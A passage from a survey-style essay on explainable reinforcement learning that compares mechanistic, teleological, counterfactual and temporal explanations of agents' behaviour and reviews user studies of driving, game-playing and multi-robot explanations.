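4. If there is no such path, the samples may have missed it. The method therefore runs the policy again, starting from states that match the user's plan as far as possible, and repeats the search.
5. If the search still fails, the method finds the first task in the plan that can't happen. It compares the states in which the robots complete that task with the other states, reduces the difference to the shortest logical description, and turns this into a sentence.
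6. It corrects that part of the plan and checks again, until it has explained every failure.

The user in the example gets two explanations. The robots can't start by removing the obstacle because they must put out the fire first, and robot I can't rescue the victim alone because it needs help from robot III.

In tests with up to nine agents, explaining an impossible plan took between 2 seconds and about 2 minutes. The team asked 88 people to use the explanations to judge whether a new plan would work. With the new explanations, they answered an average of 3.1 of 4 questions correctly, compared with 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-agent method. They also rated the new explanations higher on four of seven measures, including understanding and satisfaction, but not significantly higher on completeness, reliability or trust.

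The gap in correct answers is so large partly because the older method explained only the first failure and could miss the need for cooperation, which made some questions impossible to answer. Guessing "yes" or "no" would have given about 2 correct answers out of 4, so people with the older explanations must often have been misled or chosen "not sure". The study shows that people need to hear about every failure, but it does not show that explanations about order are better than other kinds.

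The word "must" in these explanations is also too strong for what the method can establish. The method shows only that the robots put out the fire first in every sampled run in which they removed the obstacle. The fire may block the way to the obstacle, or the robots may be able to remove the obstacle first but never have learned to. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) makes a related point about the team's earlier question-answering method, whose answers concern likely paths rather than one particular run.

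When agents act separately, the order of their tasks may not even be known. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) considers agents that see only their own surroundings and share no clock. If one agent finishes task B and two others finish task C, their records may not show which came first. The paper's method draws a diagram that links two tasks only if the records settle their order, and it marks everything else with "may". An explanation might therefore state that task A must come before task C and that task B may need to. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanations were uncertain. Uncertain conditions still seemed useful in a study of 21 people, who predicted the agents' behaviour better with these explanations than with ones that left out uncertain conditions, although the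 explanations differed in other ways too.

### A fourth type or a second dimension

One could count temporal explanations as a separate type, alongside mechanistic, teleological and counterfactual ones. The drone example seems to support this, because the only relevant difference between the routes is when the points arrive. Explanations about order may also refer to neither another agent's action nor a reward.

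Listing temporal explanations alongside mechanistic, teleological and counterfactual ones would mix answers to different questions. "Mechanistic" and "teleological" describe what an explanation cites. "Counterfactual" describes how it is supported, since a simulated alternative can support either a mechanistic or a teleological explanation. "Temporal" describes when something happens, or in what order. The drone's explanation is both temporal and teleological because it cites future points and their timing. Mayr's term "ultimate" causes led to decades of confusion because it covered both when a cause operated and what kind of explanation it provided.

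The alternative is to treat time as a second dimension. Every kind of explanation can then cite something nearer or further away in time, as in this invented version of the lane change.

| Kind | Nearer in time | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents' actions | The vehicle ahead is braking | It cut in five seconds ago |
| Inner workings | The latest calculation favoured the left lane | An earlier one had ruled out the right lane |
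| Training history | Rewards from the last stage of training | Rewards from the first stage |
| Future reward | The car avoids braking hard in two seconds | It arrives sooner in ten minutes |

CEMA's time slices already divide mechanistic causes in this way, and *TalkToAgent* does the same for rewards. Existing classifications mostly fit this view too. Saulières sorts explanations by what they explain and how, and groups a method that predicts the next rewards with other reward-based explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) introduces the whole field under the heading "Temporal Explanations", but none of its levels of explanation is specifically for time. The levels start with an agent's immediate reaction, then add its goal, and then the other actors around it.

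*Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (2021) contrasts "immediate" explanations of single steps with "temporal" ones, which pick out the most important states in a longer run. People rated the two about equally on most measures, but thought the temporal ones related the agent's actions to its goals significantly better. Covering a longer period therefore gave people a better teleological explanation.

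Even when an agent acts because a certain amount of time has passed, the explanation is one by inner workings. A traffic light may turn green because it has been red for 60 seconds, with no car or reward involved, but the 60 seconds matter only because a timer counts them. If the timer had stopped, the light would have stayed red. Mayr's warbler likewise responds to day length because its body can detect it, and the drone prefers early coins because its value function discounts late ones.

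Explanations about order are harder to classify. A taxi can't drop off a passenger it hasn't picked up, which seems to be a precondition rather than a purpose or a cause of any particular event. But preconditions need not involve time. "Robot I needs robot III to help" doesn't involve order, yet Boggess and colleagues' 2023 method produces it by the same steps as "the fire must come first". If these explanations form a separate type, that type covers whatever a task requires, including order.

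The useful answers to "Why did it change lanes now?" are mechanistic or teleological, even though the question asks about a time and so should be the best case for a separate type. The other vehicle's braking explains why the car changed lanes now rather than earlier, and future reward often explains why it did so now rather than later. The answer "because two seconds had passed since the other vehicle braked" explains the lane change only if something in the car took two seconds to respond.

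How much waiting matters depends on how long it delays the reward. Suppose the car gets a reward of 10 on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.95. If it changes lanes now, it arrives in 20 steps and the discounted reward is about 3.58. If the gap in the next lane will stay open, waiting one step delays arrival by one step, and the discounted reward falls only to 3.41. If the gap is about to close and waiting would mean arriving in 30 steps, it falls to 2.15.

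Towers and colleagues found a real case of the milder kind in the submarine game Seaquest. The agent expects a reward slightly sooner if it fires now than if it does nothing for a step, and after that the two forecasts are the same. "To hit the target" is a good answer to why it fired at all, but the answer to why it fired now rather than a moment later is that waiting would have made almost no difference.

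## What people learn from each kind of explanation

Someone who asks why the Seaquest agent fired may find the answer "to hit the target" satisfying but still be unable to predict its next shot. According to *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025), researchers who test explanations of agents usually ask people to rate how good the explanations seem, and less often measure what people can do with them. One of the most direct comparisons of mechanistic and teleological explanations also relies on ratings.

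### How people explain a car's behaviour

In their 2025 study of self-driving cars, Gyevnar and colleagues made 14 short animations of driving scenes and recruited 54 people in the United States to explain them. Each person watched seven scenes, knew where the blue car was heading, and answered four prompts about each scene:

- Descriptive: describe what the car did.
- Teleological: explain why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal.
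- Mechanistic: explain how the scene influenced it to take these actions.
- Counterfactual: describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

In one scene, the car turns right at a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians. One person answered the teleological prompt by writing that the car was obeying traffic laws and keeping the pedestrians safe. A mechanistic answer was that the waiting pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn influenced the car. A counterfactual answer was that the car could have sped up immediately if there had been no pedestrians.

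Another 382 people then rated the 986 usable answers to the last three prompts. Each watched one scene and rated 13 explanations of it, so every explanation received five to seven ratings. The team averaged the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail into a single quality score. They published the explanations and ratings as the HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions) dataset.

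Compared with the counterfactual prompt, the mechanistic prompt raised quality by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) and the teleological prompt raised it by 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13). Trust was only 0.04 higher with each, and the interval for the teleological prompt included zero.

The teleological and mechanistic prompts did about equally well, so these results do not show that people prefer purposes to mechanisms. Both did better only than the counterfactual prompt, where people had to change the scene rather than explain the car's behaviour, and the car's new actions could be bad ones. The raters judged the answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did, which put the counterfactual answers at a disadvantage.

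Raters also judged how far each explanation concerned the car's goals (how teleological it seemed), the other traffic, and the road layout or traffic laws. How teleological an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its rated quality. This held for answers to all three prompts, so a mechanistic answer that also mentioned a goal tended to get a higher rating. Mentions of traffic and road layout also predicted quality, but less well.

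This result calls for caution for two reasons. The same people judged both the content and the quality of each explanation, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on every scale. The raters could also see the traffic but did not know where the car was heading, so explanations that mentioned a goal may have scored well because they gave the raters new information. Telling half the raters the car's destination could test this.

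Raters judged that 719 of the 986 explanations (73%) combined at least two kinds. Even among the 361 answers to the descriptive prompt, 138 (38%) used the language of purpose, such as "in order to". Because of this overlap, comparing prompts may understate the difference between purely mechanistic and purely teleological explanations.

Gyevnar and colleagues called the vehicle a "self-driving car" for half of the 54 writers and a "car" for the rest. The label made no difference to how teleological the explanations seemed or how highly people rated them. So people seem to write about a machine's purposes as readily as a human driver's. But every rater read the words "self-driving car", so the study can't show whether people accept a teleological explanation more readily when they think a human is driving.

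### Why counterfactuals did better with a simple algorithm

Earlier studies had found that people prefer counterfactual explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues describe one from 2023 by Celar and Byrne, in which an algorithm decided whether someone had drunk too much alcohol to drive. Some participants read that drinking five units had caused the person to be over the limit, and others read that the person would have been under it after three. The counterfactual explanations satisfied people more and helped them more in predicting the system's decisions.

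Gyevnar and colleagues think the difference comes from the kind of system being explained. An algorithm that checks a limit follows a simple rule, but a self-driving car is complex enough that people take the intentional stance and expect an explanation to mention goals. The counterfactual prompt concerned changes to the scene rather than to the car's own action, which discouraged people from mentioning a purpose.

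This is plausible, but the studies also differ in other ways. In the alcohol example, the counterfactual explanation contains more information. Someone who is told that five units is too many and three is not knows the limit is between them, while someone given the mechanistic explanation learns only that five is too many. That difference alone could explain the better predictions. In the scene with the pedestrians, by contrast, most people could already guess that the car would have kept going without them.

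### How purposes change judgments about causes

Thinking about purposes can also change which events people count as causes. Lombrozo (2010) tested this with stories in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*. In one, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. Bob starts to pull out the power cord, which would keep the music from starting, but Carol steps on the cord. The ball hits the button and the music plays.

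The music depended on both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's action was physically connected to the button. Carol stopped Bob from interfering. In the first experiment, 64 people rated how appropriate it was to call each woman a cause of the music. Alice and Carol got about the same rating when both had acted deliberately, but Alice's was higher when both had acted by accident.

Lombrozo proposes that deliberate actions invite teleological explanations, and that people who think about a goal care less about the route to it. She quotes William James on the difference between Romeo and iron filings. Filings separated from a magnet by a card press against the card, but Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet. Because the same end could have been reached another way, what matters is whether the outcome depended on someone's action. Accidents have only a mechanistic explanation, and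 physical contact counts for more.

The intention may have just drawn attention to Carol. To rule this out, Lombrozo gave 239 people either a normal story or one with a deviant causal chain, like the frightened climber's. In the deviant version, Alice still wants music, but the thought of throwing the ball makes her so nervous that she loses hold of it, and it happens to fly towards the button. Carol wants music too, and stumbles onto the cord. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average ratings for Alice's and Carol's roles were 4.94 and 4.59 in the normal stories, and 4.75 and 3.88 in the deviant ones. The gap therefore widened from 0.35 to 0.87, although the intentions were the same. But almost all of the increase came from a second story, about an order for office supplies. In the juggling story, the gap was 0.60 in the normal version and 0.64 in the deviant one.

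The best evidence comes from an experiment whose examples involved no human actions. Its 192 participants read several examples, including one about a shrimp whose food contains three chemicals. Chemical A makes the shrimp's skin reflect ultraviolet light, B neutralises A, and C stops B from doing so. Half also read that reflecting this light helps the shrimp regulate its temperature, and that it evolved to eat the foods containing A and C for this reason. Across the examples, information about purpose raised the ratings for the cause in C's position but not for the one in A's. The chemistry was the same in both versions, so the purpose seems to have made the difference. The effect was smaller than for deliberate human actions, and people still rated A above C.

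If these results carry over to traffic, a teleological explanation could make people more willing to accept indirect causes. In the scenario where CEMA's car merges into a queue, the car at the head of the queue keeps the gap open just by standing still. A passenger thinking about what the merge achieves may accept the stationary car as a cause more readily than one thinking about what made their own car move into the gap.

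### Ratings and trust in CEMA's user study

CEMA's designers asked 200 people to rate its explanations alongside human ones. For each of four driving scenarios, they combined five explanations generated by CEMA with the 25 human-written ones rated highest in an earlier round. Each participant rated ten of these 30 on a five-point scale, and half of the participants saw CEMA's in bold.

Overall, the ratings for CEMA's explanations and the human ones did not differ significantly. This is a good result for a system that builds its sentences from a list of traffic features. The designers also report that CEMA did significantly better when its explanations were not in bold, but the coefficients they published imply something else. For people with no experience of self-driving cars, the fitted ratings are:

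| | CEMA's explanations | Human explanations |
|---|---|---|
| CEMA's in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 |
| No bold | 3.09 | 3.10 |

By these figures, CEMA matched the human explanations when nothing marked its own, and bold type may have helped it.

Half of the participants answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before rating the explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards. They had read both CEMA's and human explanations, so the comparison can't show which kind raised trust. People who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted the cars more, but they may have liked the explanations because they already trusted the cars.

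Higher trust in the car is desirable only if it is warranted. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people tell a safe manoeuvre from a dangerous one or predict what the car would do next.

### Reward bars and saliency maps

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) directly measured how well 124 people without AI training understood an agent they watched play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice and, in three of the four groups, an explanation.

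One group saw reward bars, which are teleological explanations based on reward decomposition. The bars show how much future reward of each type the agent expects from each action. Another group saw saliency maps, which are closer to mechanistic explanations and highlight the features of the game that most affect the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

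Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. The two kinds of explanation seemed to teach different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed a flaw in the agent's estimates had also seen them. The flaw was that the agent predicted large penalties for harming friendly units, although after training it attacked them only if it had no other choice. It had learned to predict these penalties while it was still exploring at random and sometimes hit friendly units. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, ten had seen saliency maps.

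Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. No group improved over the session, and results varied greatly between decisions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. Some participants complained of having too much to take in. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined.

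### Guessing an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help people work out an agent's goal. The researchers trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving, or for losing a life quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose among the four goals, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

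| What people saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent playing on from a similar situation | 53.0% |
| A forecast of the agent's next 40 rewards | 34.9% |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecast is the most explicitly teleological of the four explanations, but it helped people much less than watching the agent did. It was useful mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, people did little better than chance. The forecast shows the size and timing of the agent's expected rewards, but not what they are for.

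With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume a network attends to the same things they themselves would if they had that goal. With the sentences about the next action, people were instead biased towards "survive", choosing it 144 times out of 400 although it was correct only 100 times, perhaps because it seems a sensible goal for a player.

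How easy people found the task and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. More confident answers were more often right for the videos, but more often wrong for the sentences about the next action.

### When the reader is a language model

Gyevnár and colleagues measured both liking and learning when they evaluated AXIS, the system in which a language model queries a driving simulator before explaining a car's behaviour. Another language model, Claude 3.5, read the explanations instead of a person. It scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for preference, which combined completeness, satisfaction, trustworthiness and detail. It also scored correctness by comparing the explanation with one written by the researchers, and tried to identify the car's goal and next action from four options each.

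The table gives each model's results when it explained the scene unaided, followed by its results with AXIS.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Preference | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
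| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |
| No explanation | | | 56% | 53% |

AXIS raised correctness for all five models and goal prediction for four. Its explanations helped Claude predict the car's goal much more than its next action. Averaged over the models, Claude identified the goal about 66% of the time with AXIS explanations, 52% with unaided explanations and 56% with none. It predicted the next action about 57% of the time with AXIS explanations, and about 53% with unaided explanations or with none.

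Some explanations made predictions worse. After reading Llama's unaided explanations, Claude predicted the next action correctly only 27% of the time, about half as often as with no explanation. Preference was a poor guide to usefulness. AXIS increased preference most for DeepSeek-V3's explanations, but action predictions based on them became less accurate. GPT-4.1's explanations became less popular with AXIS but more useful for both predictions.

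The accuracies have standard errors of about ten percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. The team also reported AXIS's results for the round of questioning whose explanation Claude had scored highest for preference and correctness, which may overstate the system's performance. Claude's preferences also differ from a typical passenger's, since it often gave low preference scores to explanations that left out exact times or distances, which many people would find superfluous. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human readers.

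Most AXIS explanations contain both mechanistic and teleological content, so the evaluation can't show which was responsible for the results. For example, one explanation generated by GPT-4.1 describes a lane change as a way to avoid a conflict with vehicle 1 and maintain speed.

### Satisfying explanations that are false

People can find a teleological explanation satisfying even when it is wrong. They would probably rate "to avoid crashing" highly as an explanation of the lunar lander's behaviour near the ground, although bonus rewards determined most of its decisions. The HEADD ratings can't reveal such errors because nobody compared the explanations with how a planner worked. Gyevnar and colleagues also warn that companies could exploit the appeal of teleological explanations. After an accident, an explanation of what the car "wanted" might draw attention away from the people who designed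 it.

One safeguard is to give each purpose a reliability score. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes how to do this for real driving data, using the method of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues. The method scores each desire, such as stopping at a stop sign, by the probability that the car will go on to fulfil it. This probability depends on both what the car chooses and what its surroundings allow, so a low score might mean that the car is not trying to fulfil the desire, or that it is trying but has little chance.

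Montese therefore proposes comparing the score with the highest one the car could reach if it always chose the best action for that desire. If a car scores 0.3 and the maximum is also 0.3, it is doing all it can, but if the maximum is 0.9, it is probably pursuing something else. High scores can still mislead, because a car stuck in a queue at a stop sign will almost certainly stop there whatever it is trying to do, so both its score and the maximum will be close to 1.

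Another safeguard is to test what people can do after reading an explanation. *Objective Metrics* compares four such tests.

| What people must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict the agent's next action or actions | Reveals little about behaviour that takes hundreds of steps |
| Choose the agent's goal from a list | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
| Predict its next intermediate goal | Researchers do not agree on what counts as one |
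| Find a change to the situation that would alter its action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |

Some researchers combine tests like these with ratings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) aims to measure how well people recognise the cause of an agent's failure separately from their satisfaction, trust and mental effort. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asks people whether an explanation is helpful and which move it leads them to expect.

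Gyevnar and Towers point out that goal prediction can't test an explanation that states the goal, and next-action prediction can't test one that states the next action. This makes it hard to compare mechanistic and teleological explanations fairly. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, for example, participants told that the agent acted "to eat the dots" would have scored nearly 100%, but only because that was one of the answer options.

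Scoring goal predictions also requires a correct answer, and Towers and colleagues used the reward from training. That reward can differ from the goal the agent learned. In CoinRun, someone who correctly said that the agent was running to the end of the level would have been marked wrong.

Asking people to predict what the agent will do in new situations would avoid both problems, because the correct answer is what the agent does. Suppose one passenger hears that the car changed lanes "to get there sooner" and another hears that it did so "because the vehicle ahead braked". We then ask both what the car will do if the vehicle ahead brakes but the next lane is even slower. If the car changes lanes only to save time, it will stay where it is, and the first passenger is more likely to predict this. But if it changes lanes whenever a vehicle ahead brakes, the second passenger will do better,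 even if the first explanation was more satisfying.
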